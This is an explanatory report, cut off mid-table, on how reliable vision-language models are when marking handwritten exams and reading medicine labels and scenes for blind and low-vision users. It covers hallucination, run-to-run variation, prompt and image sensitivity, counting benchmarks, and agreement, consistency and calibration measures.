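# The reliability of vision-language models in grading student work and assisting blind and low-vision people

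## How vision-language models are used to grade work and assist blind people

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and writes text in response. Some papers call it a multimodal large language model. Two of its uses are marking students' handwritten work and telling blind and low-vision people (people with no sight, or with sight loss that glasses do not correct) what a phone camera is pointing at. In both uses, someone acts on what the model wrote, often without checking the picture, which blind and low-vision users often cannot do.

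The models are often right, but their errors are hard to predict. A model can give a different answer about the same photo a minute later, and wrong answers tend to be as fluent as right ones.

### From photograph to answer

Two hypothetical photographs illustrate these uses of vision-language models. The first shows a student's attempt to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. The student wrote 3x − 2 = 12, then 3x = 14, then x = 14/3. The marking scheme gives one mark for expanding the bracket, one for correctly rearranging whatever equation the student has reached, and one for the answer x = 6. A careful teacher would award one mark out of three, for the rearrangement. The second photograph shows a medicine box, slightly out of focus, taken by a blind person who wants to know how strong the tablets are. The box reads 2.5 mg, but the blur makes the decimal point hard to see.

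*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that joins the two.

The encoder starts with a grid of numbers, usually three colour values for every pixel. The common type cuts this grid into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. A photo of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels yields 100 × 75 = 7,500 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. Many systems shrink the photo first, which leaves fewer patches and less detail. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It then runs the vectors through a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which updates each vector with information from the others. After this step, the vector for a patch containing a short horizontal stroke can also reflect the "3x" to its left and the "2" to its right,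 which make the stroke a minus sign. Vo calls the finished vectors visual tokens.

Small marks can be lost at this stage. The decimal point on the medicine box may cover only a few pixels in one patch, and blur mixes those pixels with the white card around them. If the visual tokens no longer encode the decimal point, the later stages can't recover it from the image, and any output about it is a guess.

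Next, the model combines the image with the request. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector as well. The request for the algebra script contains the question and the whole marking scheme, while the one for the medicine box is a single sentence. Some models place the visual tokens in the same sequence as the text tokens. Others keep them separate and connect them to the language model through extra layers, a method called cross-attention.

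The language model then produces the answer one token at a time. In symbols, the probability of an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is

p(t₁, …, tₙ | image, request) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, image, request)

which means that each token's probability depends on the picture, the request and every token already written. At each step the software either takes the likeliest token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the answer, and repeats.

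Suppose the model's answer about the medicine box so far is "Each tablet contains". For the next piece of text, the model might give a 55% probability to "25" and 40% to "2", which would lead to "2.5" (these figures are invented). If the software picks "25", the user hears that each tablet contains 25 mg, ten times the real strength, but doesn't hear the 55% probability.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in the model's answer that the image does not support. The model's design can lead to hallucinations. According to Vo, the language model supplies "rich world knowledge", which can help identify a soup from half a label but can also lead the model to add details that the image doesn't show. For example, medicine boxes usually carry an expiry date, so a model may state one even when the date is outside the photo.

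Under this definition, a claim that the image does not support is a hallucination even if it is true. For example, a model hallucinates if it gives the usual strength of a familiar brand without seeing it in the image and happens to be right. Omissions do not count, although leaving "contains peanuts" out of a description could put someone in hospital. A wrong mark based on a perfect reading of a student's script does not count either, because it is an error of judgement.

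Over-correction is a kind of hallucination in marking in which the model transcribes a student's mistake as if the student had written the correct thing. Here the model would report the first line of the algebra as 3x − 6 = 12. It would then award the mark for expanding the bracket, which the student did not earn, and withhold the mark for rearranging, because 3x = 14 no longer follows. The total would still be one out of three, so anyone checking only totals would count the grading as correct, even though the student gets wrong feedback on both steps.

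### Marking tools in late 2026

Schools and universities use AI in marking to very different degrees. Gradescope, a grading platform, uses it cautiously. According to Turnitin's *Transform grading into learning with Gradescope*, instructors can scan in handwritten answers and diagrams, and the software suggests groups of similar short answers for the instructor to review. Stanford Teaching Commons adds that Gradescope's AI features recognise handwriting and match scans to students' names. These functions mostly organise the work for a person to mark.

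Double Marker gives AI more of the work. It handles mock papers in English for the GCSE, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. No More Marking's *Double Marker* explains that pupils write in printed booklets, and the school cuts off the spines and scans the pages. AI transcribes the scripts and ranks them by comparative judgement, which compares their overall quality without a marking scheme. Each teacher then marks a sample of about six or seven scripts against the exam board's scheme, without seeing the AI's results. The software uses the teachers' marks to convert each script's place in the ranking into a score, such as 27 out of 40. It flags scripts on which teacher and AI differ widely, and a senior marker can override the AI. Fourteen schools took part in a pilot in June and July 2026, and the company filled all 50 school places for a second round in the autumn.

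The fitting step can correct an AI that is too harsh or too generous overall, but not a misread line in an answer that no teacher sampled. No More Marking describes the AI ranking as extremely reliable, but the company sells the system.

Singapore's education ministry has built Markly, a tool that drafts feedback on essays. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, reports that geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can already use it, and that some secondary schools are piloting it in English, history and social studies. Teachers review, edit or reject each suggestion before students see it. Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in the pilot, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that the tool could pick up his style. His class then went through six drafts in about three weeks, which he said would have taken him most of a term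 by hand. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off and grades the final work himself. Tushara does not mention handwriting or scans, so the report is better evidence of how schools divide marking between teachers and software than of how well the software reads a page.

A teacher can also upload the marking scheme and a photo of the algebra script to a general chatbot instead of using specialist software.

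### Tools for blind and low-vision people

Before AI models could answer open questions about a photo, blind people relied on other people to answer them. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) traces this history. With VizWiz, a blind person sent a photo and a recorded question, and crowd workers wrote back. Researchers later turned VizWiz photos and questions into a public dataset for testing models. Then came video services such as Be My Eyes, which connects callers to untrained volunteers, and Aira, which connects them to trained professionals. Microsoft's Seeing AI app identifies objects through the phone's camera without a human helper, but Xie and colleagues group it with an earlier generation of tools that did not take follow-up questions. In 2023 Be My Eyes added Be My AI, which ran on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4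 that accepts images. Xie and colleagues describe Be My AI as the first assistive system of its kind built on such a model.

The user takes a photo, and Be My AI describes it. The user can then ask questions, send more photos or call a sighted volunteer, according to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*. OpenAI processes the photos. If a photo is out of focus or badly framed, the app is supposed to ask for another.

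Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 people, ten blind and four with low vision, who had used Be My AI for at least two months. Half used it to read things such as mail, newspapers and labels. Others had it describe the rows of buttons on a microwave or tell cans apart. It did worse with dials. Six participants said it described washing machines or thermostats inadequately. One of them gave up and called a volunteer, who talked her through turning a thermostat from 69 to 71. Because the participants had chosen the app and kept using it, the interviews show what it is good for in daily life but not how often it errs.

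Google's Guided Vision, launched on 1 October 2026, is a mode of the Gemini Live voice assistant that uses live video on Android phones. It describes aloud what the camera shows, takes questions, and tells the user to pan right, tilt down or step back when the view is poor (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*). Typical tasks include reading tiny labels, finding a dropped earbud and matching clothes. According to Android, Google also lets users of TalkBack, Android's built-in screen reader, ask Gemini about the descriptions it gives.

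Google developed Guided Vision with Aira, and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers took part. The two companies had announced a joint pilot in 2025 (Danielsen, 2025, *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project*). The pilot offered testers an earlier prototype with "live, professional, human oversight" (Google DeepMind, *Project Astra*). Keverenge does not mention such oversight in the public version.

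Camera glasses would free the user's hands, but neither Be My AI nor Aira's AI service worked with them when the companies wrote their help pages. Without glasses, users have to aim and focus a phone whose screen they may not be able to see.

It can also be hard to know which model an app is using. On 15 September, two weeks before Guided Vision appeared, Li (2026) reported a new model for Gemini Live in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail & Keep*. Be My Eyes names OpenAI on its help page but doesn't give a model version. A 2024 test of one of these apps may therefore have evaluated a model that the app no longer uses.

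### What a mistake costs

A mark can decide whether a student passes a course or gets a university place, so exam systems let people challenge it. Ofqual (2026), the exams regulator for England, covers reviews of marking and appeals in its guide for schools. Its working paper *Principles of AI use in marking* states that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark does not comply with its rules for the qualifications it oversees. Mock exams and draft feedback carry less risk, which may be why Double Marker and Markly started with them.

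Appeals are unlikely to correct a mark that is too high. The script is kept, so another examiner can reread it, but someone has to complain first, and few students do so when the error is in their favour.

Misreading a medicine box can injure someone within the hour. Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) forbids users to rely on Be My AI for prescription doses, for checking food for allergens, or for anything else critical to health or safety. It also urges those who do so anyway to have a human review the result before acting, so the company evidently expects some users to ignore the ban. The temptation is understandable, since doses are in small print and people use these apps to read small print. According to Keverenge, Google's warning about Guided Vision covers navigation, obstacles and replacing a white cane, while the suggested uses include reading tiny labels.

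If a model misreads "2.5 mg" on a medicine box as "25 mg", a sighted person who doubts the answer can look at the box. A blind person may have no independent way to read it and no reason to doubt the answer. Xie and colleagues found that blind users drew on memory, reasoning and experience to work around the limits of the app they used. Someone who has taken 2.5 mg tablets for years would probably question "25 mg", but someone opening a new prescription would have less basis for doubting it.

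### Four meanings of "unreliable"

"Unreliable" can mean any of four things, and a model can fail in one of these ways while doing well in the others.

A vision-language model may be wrong often enough that, over a large number of photos, it gets too many doses or marks wrong. The error rate depends heavily on the photos, and a model that does well on clean scans may do badly on pictures taken in a dim kitchen.

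A vision-language model may answer differently when given the same image and request again, which is called run-to-run variation. Two students who wrote identical solutions could then get different marks, which is unfair even if the average mark is right. A blind user who hears "25 mg" and then "2.5 mg" is at least warned of an error, but hearing "25 mg" five times doesn't prove the reading is correct, because a model can repeat the same misreading every time.

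A vision-language model may change its answer when the image or request changes in small ways that should not matter. For example, a user might tilt the phone slightly, or ask "This is the 25 mg box, isn't it?" instead of "What strength is this?", or a school might scan an algebra script a shade darker. Repeating an identical request will not expose this fault, because a model can answer identical inputs consistently and still have it.

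Finally, the model may be wrong without any sign of doubt. This is a problem of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that misreads one box in ten but flags nearly all of those as unreadable would be safer for a blind user than one that misreads one in fifty and gives every dose without a caveat. Be My AI's requests for a better photo are meant to signal doubt. They are most likely to help when the whole picture is dark or blurred, and less likely to help with the medicine box, where nearly everything is legible and only a decimal point is missing.

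## Why the same image can get different answers

An app can read the same photo of a medicine box as 25 mg and, a minute later, as 2.5 mg. The difference can come from the software that runs the model, the request, or the company replacing the model. Developers can prevent some of this variation. Asking again doesn't expose the errors that are hardest to notice, because the model repeats them every time.

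### Random sampling

Most services draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. In the invented medicine-box example, these were 55% for "25" and 40% for "2", the start of "2.5". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If one other token has the remaining 5%, the three probabilities become about 65%, 34% and under 1%. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the formula and takes the most likely token.

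A single random draw can affect everything the model writes after it. If a model marking the algebra script happens to begin with "The student expands the bracket correctly", it will probably award the mark.

Where the model's maker allows it, developers can set the temperature to zero. They can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that the draws are the same each time. App users rarely get either option. Neither setting ensures a correct answer. With sampling, the model in the example gives the true strength in about 40% of runs, but at temperature zero it gives the wrong strength, 25 mg, every time.

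### Rounding differences

Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model performs a very large number of such additions for each token.

The order of addition can change because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up the sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work by He and Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the variation users notice to this cause. A blind user's answer can therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

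A small numerical difference between runs usually doesn't affect the answer. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), it can change the chosen token when the two leading candidates are almost tied. It wouldn't reverse a lead of 55% to 40%, but it might reverse one of 47.51% to 47.49%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, with sampling on, the effect was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. A smudged digit is more likely than a crisp one to produce probabilities in that middle range.

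The number format matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two 16-bit formats on four small text-only models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The probability of the top token fluctuated roughly 5 to 11 times as much with BF16 as with FP16, which keeps more significant digits.

Operators can remove the batch effect by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that model-serving software has begun to include these routines. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that identical output has drawbacks. Whoever runs the servers decides whether to use the routines, so a school or an app user can't make that choice.

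### The wording of the request

Models can respond differently to a question that suggests an answer than to an open one. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBlindnessEval*, tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on 500 images like those in colour-blindness tests, where coloured dots form a number against a background of other dots. When the question named the correct number, GPT-4o correctly said yes in 94% of cases. When it named a wrong number, GPT-4o correctly said no in only 55%. When asked what the number was, GPT-4o got 31% right, while 20 people with normal colour vision averaged 89% on a small sample of the images. Claude 3 Haiku instead said no to almost every suggested number, so it was right in 99.8% of cases when the number was wrong and 0.8% when it was correct.

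Those models are long out of date and the images were deliberately hard, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current apps perform. The results still show why asking "Is this the 25 mg box?" is riskier than asking "What strength is this?"

A school can send the same request with every script so that differences in wording don't favour some students over others, though it could still be a bad request. Blind users come up with new wording for each question, usually without knowing which wording works best.

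### Resolution, cropping and rotation

If a system halves a photo's width and height before encoding it, a decimal point four pixels wide shrinks to two. Cropping the photo to the label first leaves more pixels for the print. Moving the phone slightly shifts every stroke relative to the grid of patches, so the encoder receives different numbers for the same word. Rotating the phone does the same and tilts the letters, so it could plausibly change an answer too, though this is an inference from how encoders work, not a measured result.

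Changes to an image that look harmless to a person can alter many of a model's answers. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three small open models 42,078 questions from 12 existing benchmarks, first with the original pictures and then with greyscale versions. The answer changed for 20% of the questions with Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 17% with Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 10% with LLaVA-v1.6 7B. Accuracy fell by only three to four points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the instability. A few questions presumably needed colour, so some of the changes were reasonable.

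The font can also change a model's answer. On images without distracting dots, Ling and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL 7B, a 2024 model, correctly read 97% of the numbers in Arial but 70% in DejaVu Sans.

Zooming in, an obvious remedy, has had mixed results. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models crops and magnified views of the part of the picture containing the answer. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several open models improved little on average or did worse.

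Schools can control much of this by scanning every script at the same settings. Someone holding a phone over a kitchen counter can't.

### Model updates

A company can replace the model behind an app without telling anyone. The same image can then get a different answer, even with identical wording and a temperature of zero, because a different model is processing the request. If the switch happened halfway through grading a class's work, two models with different grading tendencies would have graded the students.

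Upgrading a model can change its answers substantially. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2%, and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, scored 65.6%. Both were announced releases, not silent updates. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had removed questions that models found easy and did not say which models they used to identify those questions. Even after an upgrade, the new model may get some questions wrong that the old one got right.

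Developers can often request a fixed version of a model by name until its maker retires it, but app users get whichever version the app is running.

### Answering from expectation

A model that answers from what is usual rather than from what is in the picture tends to give the same wrong answer every time. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, using altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas-style logo with a fourth stripe. The leading models at the time counted correctly in 17% of cases on average. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the background had evidently helped trigger the usual answer.

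In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues used pictures from the same collection to find where in the network the correct count gets lost. They assembled 197 pairs, each with a normal picture and one edited to change the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three. Asked the same question about both pictures, Qwen2.5-VL 3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal ones and 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the normal count for the edited picture too. Changing "How many legs does this animal have?" to "Count the legs of this animal" barely helped, and the model still gave the normal count for the edited picture in 120 of 132 pairs.

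The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read a count from the model's internal state at each layer. When the final answer had followed expectation, a probe at some middle layer had given the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. In those cases, evidence from the picture had reached the middle layers but was overridden later.

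Probes can pick up information that a model never uses, so Zhou and colleagues also intervened directly. While the 3B model processed a normal picture, they replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the edited picture. Doing this in the early and middle layers hardly changed the answer. The effect began at around layer 21 of 36 and more than tripled at layer 27. They ran this experiment only on the 3B model, and the layers that matter may be different in a much larger one.

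Zhou and colleagues also blurred the pictures in the 12 benchmarks in seven steps, until even outlines were unrecognisable. Averaged over the benchmarks, 32% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 29% from the 7B version and 48% from LLaVA stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct. The researchers conclude that benchmarks give credit for answers that don't depend on the blurred detail.

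A less damning explanation for the RePOPE figures is that the models could be reading sharp pictures properly and saying "no" whenever they can't make anything out. If half the correct answers are "no", about half of such a model's answers would stay the same after blurring. Those answers would be as accurate as before, while overall accuracy would fall to around 50%, which is close to what happened. The blur test is therefore better evidence that these models guess when they should decline to answer, which matters to blind users because their photos are often blurred. The edited pairs are stronger evidence that the models disregard what a clear picture shows.

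Larger models have the problem too. Sun and colleagues reported in July 2026 that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. Their prompts mentioned the usual answer before asking the question, so this was a stress test and doesn't show how accurate the models are in everyday use.

Worked examples can sometimes overcome a model's expectations about what a picture shows. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put 16 pictures with correct answers into the request before asking about a new one. Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. The model evidently had much of the necessary ability but wasn't using it by default. On counting, though, the examples lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points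 on ordinary animals, the kind people mostly photograph.

In marking, the same tendency could produce over-correction, since the correct line of algebra is usually also the more familiar one.

### Simple visual tasks in late 2026

A model that is good at difficult mathematics may not be able to count. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) compared published human scores with those of six leading models: GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max.

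| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Other five models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with diagrams | 92.5 | 78.8–82.3 | 78.7 |
| Reading text | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
| Spatial puzzles in two dimensions | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial puzzles in three dimensions | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 | 94.1 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 | 98.9 |

All six models scored higher than people on mathematics and at least 11 points lower on counting. These gaps are too large to dismiss, even though the human scores come from different tests with different participants.

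A hard mathematics problem may depend on only a few facts in the diagram. Once the model has extracted them, it can work through the rest in text, where knowledge of similar problems helps. Counting 40 overlapping rings takes almost no reasoning or knowledge of rings, but the model has to locate each ring exactly once.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) separated reading a scene's layout from reasoning about it. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash judged statements about computer-drawn scenes, such as whether a cube would fit through a gap between two other objects. A nearby cube can look wider than a distant gap that it would easily pass through. Working from the picture at low reasoning effort, the models were right 76–86% of the time. When they received the objects' ground coordinates as text, with a definition of each relation, they were right 99–100% of the time. The models could reason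 about the layout but had trouble extracting it from the picture.

Dan built the statements so that the flat image suggested the right answer in exactly half of them. On scenes of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored 96% on that half and 61% on the other. The gap ranged from 18 to 37 points across the three models and all difficulty levels. Without two relations whose misleading statements were also hard for other reasons, it ranged from 7 to 29 points. The gap changed by only about a point when Dan repeated the test, so asking again would not reveal this error.

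Counting scores depend heavily on which pictures the test uses. The *Object Counting Benchmark* from Roboflow, a company with a commercial interest in computer vision, includes photos of capsules in a blister pack and screws in a bin. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 got 92.8% right at high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Neon got 92.3% at low effort, and GPT-6.2 Sol got between 88% and 90%. The scores move in steps of about 1.35 points, which implies that the test has only about 74 pictures. GPT-6.2 Sol's high-effort score ranged from 87.8% to 91.9% over three runs, a difference of about three pictures.

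No model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right in the set that Su and colleagues published in the same month. GPT-5.6 Sol got 10.7% there, but 62.4% on the counting questions in another test, PerceptionBench, according to September leaderboard figures in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026). Su and colleagues gave credit if any one of three attempts was right, so harsh marking doesn't explain the low scores. The questions were also easy for people, since three reviewers had to answer each one correctly within 60 seconds. But the researchers kept only questions that gave models trouble, so their results show that the best models can still fail on easy questions, not how often a model would miscount in daily life.

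Results on reading text are split in the same way. Models are close to solving the standard tests, and all six models that Rasheed and colleagues tested also beat the human score on documents and charts. But the best model, Qwen-3.8-Max, got 62.7% on the text questions that Su and colleagues selected.

It is harder to tell how far newer models have overcome the four-stripe logo problem, because Rasheed and colleagues included that test among their 55 benchmarks but combined its results into broader categories.

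### Random and systematic error

Suppose a model marks the same answer k times. Each mark equals the correct mark plus a fixed error b plus a random error, which averages zero and has variance σ². If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average mark is

b² + σ²/k

Averaging the answers from more runs reduces the random error but not the systematic error, even over a thousand runs.

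In an example from Su and colleagues, four models each counted rings of a certain colour three times. The correct number was 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, and the average, 85, is closer to the correct number than two of its three counts. Kimi K2.6 was the most consistent of the four models but the furthest from the correct number, with answers of 20, 18 and 16.

Averaging doesn't make sense for doses or words, so the equivalent is to take the most common answer from several runs. This helps only if the right answer is already the most likely one. In the medicine-box example, a single run has a 40% chance of giving the correct dose, 2.5 mg. The chance that at least two out of three runs give it is 35%, and with more runs the most common answer is increasingly likely to be 25 mg. Repeated runs still help if the system tells the user that the answers differ.

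Different models sometimes give the same wrong answer. In another of the examples, a comic-style speech bubble contained the nonsense word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra, Seed-Evolving, Qwen-3.8-Max and Kimi K2.6 read it three times each, and all twelve answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". A user who got a second opinion from another company's model would have heard the same wrong word. Su and colleagues chose the example because all four models had failed it, so it can't show how common such cases are.

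## How reliability is measured

Suppose two models each read 90 of 100 medicine labels correctly. One fails on the same ten blurred labels every time, while the other fails on a different ten in each test, with no pattern. Their accuracy is the same, but users of the first model could learn to get help with blurred labels, and users of the second would not know which readings to check.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They measure consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, predictability (whether confidence matches success) and safety (how severe the failures are). Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases.

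There is no objective way to decide whether an argument deserves two marks or three, so researchers compare the model's marks with those given by people. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) distinguishes agreement with an expert from consistency between runs; a model can have either without the other.

### Agreement with a human marker

Let hᵢ be the human mark for answer i, mᵢ the model's mark, and n the number of answers. The two simplest measures are

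exact agreement = (number of answers with mᵢ = hᵢ) / n

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σᵢ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Exact agreement treats a half-mark error and a three-mark error alike. Mean absolute error gives the typical size of an error in marks but ignores its direction, so it needs to be reported with the average signed difference, or bias. AlGhamdi had Claude Opus 4.6 mark handwritten computer graphics exams worth 20 marks, and compared its totals with his own on 20 papers. The mean absolute error was 0.85 marks and the bias was 0.68 in the students' favour, which implies that about 90% of the total error came from papers marked too generously.

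That study's correlation of 0.97 would not have revealed the leniency. If a model gave every student two marks fewer than the teacher did, its marks would correlate perfectly with the teacher's without ever matching them. For this reason, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, gives more weight to quadratic weighted kappa.

Quadratic weighted kappa is agreement between two markers, corrected for chance, in which large disagreements count more than small ones. On an evenly spaced mark scale it equals

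κ = 1 − [(1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²] / [(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ − hⱼ)²]

The first bracket is the average squared disagreement. The second is what that average would be if someone shuffled one marker's marks at random among the answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling would produce. Because disagreements are squared, a three-mark disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-mark disagreement.

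The chance correction matters most when nearly everyone gets the same mark. Suppose 96 of 100 students meet a rubric criterion worth one mark. A model that awards the mark to everyone, regardless of the answer, has 96% exact agreement and a kappa of 0. Another model identifies two of the four failing answers and wrongly fails two good ones. It also has 96% exact agreement, but its kappa is 0.48.

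Kappa is harder to interpret in such cases because a few answers can change it a lot. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) warns that kappa can be misleadingly high or low when marks are very skewed, and also reports the share of marks that fall within one point of each other. However, that share is always 100% on a criterion worth one mark.

### Consistency between runs

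Exact repeatability is the share of items that get the identical mark in every repeated run. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers, not from repeated marking:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(runs) + V(leftover)]

Here V stands for variance. V(runs) captures whole runs that are harsher or kinder than others, and V(leftover) captures changes to individual marks.

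In this invented example, a model marks six answers out of 10, five times each.

| Answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| F | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Four of the six answers change marks at some point, so exact repeatability is 33%. To estimate the intraclass correlation for a single run, statisticians use three mean squares, which measure how far apart the answers' averages are (MSₐ), how far apart the runs' averages are (MSᵣ), and the variation that remains (MSₑ). With n answers and R runs, the formula is

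ICC = (MSₐ − MSₑ) / [MSₐ + (R − 1)MSₑ + (R/n)(MSᵣ − MSₑ)]

Here MSₐ is 43.89, MSᵣ is 0 because every run adds up to 34, and MSₑ is 0.16. The result is 0.985, which most researchers would call excellent. If the pass mark is 5, the student who wrote answer C still fails in the third run.

The intraclass correlation is high because the answers differ so much in quality. If all six answers deserved a 6 and the model made the same four one-mark errors, the correlation would be exactly 0. The model would be just as consistent, but there would be no real differences between the answers to detect. An intraclass correlation from a mixed-ability class therefore doesn't apply to a class where everyone is close to the pass mark.

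*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports the repeatability coefficient, which is measured in marks. If the same answer is graded twice, the two marks should differ by less than this coefficient about 95% of the time. It equals 1.96 × √2 × S, where S is the typical standard deviation of one answer's marks across runs. For the table it is about one mark, and it would still be about one mark if all six answers deserved a 6. A teacher can compare it directly with the gap between grades.

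The two kinds of measure differ in the same way on real exams. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark 435 handwritten geometry scripts from a Belgian entrance exam for engineering students four times. The intraclass correlation was 0.991, yet only 49.0% of the candidates got the same total out of 40 in all four runs. Most of the changes were small, averaging 0.58 marks between any two runs, and 94.7% of candidates kept the same pass or fail result, while the result for the other 23 depended on the run.

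*Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) describes 996 short answers that three models each scored three times. For the GPT model, the single-run intraclass correlation was 0.935 but average exact agreement was 36%. For DeepSeek, the figures were 0.977 and 72%.

Exact repeatability falls as the number of runs rises, so a figure means little without the number of runs. In the invented table, two runs agree on 73% of the marks on average, but all five agree on only 33%. Exact repeatability also depends on the mark scale, since a model that can award twentieths of a mark has more possible marks to vary between than one that awards only whole marks.

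### Confidence

Calibration error puts a number on how poorly calibrated a model is. The tester sorts answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, and computes

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model reads 100 labels. It is 95% confident about 80 of them and gets 72 right, which is 90%. It is 60% confident about the other 20 and gets 9 right, which is 45%. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07, or seven percentage points.

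Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still be useless to a blind user. This model is right 81% of the time overall, so if it reported 81% confidence for every label, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the user tell correct readings from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Their third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and it reflects both calibration and discrimination. Systems that may decline to answer also need measures of risk and coverage, which are discussed under abstention.

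### High agreement, changing marks

*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed test of these measures on handwritten exams. The researchers collected 485 undergraduate exam answers in nine subjects and split the marking into 1,982 records, each holding the examiner's mark for one rubric criterion. Each criterion was worth between half a mark and four marks.

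The researchers kept 72 answers, with 291 criteria, for testing. They used most of the rest to train three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters to mark like the examiner. They trained the models with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Two other lecturers then marked all 291 test criteria without seeing the examiner's marks, the models' marks or each other's.

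| Marker | Kappa with examiner | Mean absolute error (marks) | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lecturer | 0.564 | 0.687 | 33.0% |
| Second lecturer | 0.497 | 0.746 | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untrained | 0.599 | 0.664 | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained | 0.727 | 0.435 | 60.8% |
| InternVL3 8B, untrained | 0.507 | 0.742 | 26.1% |
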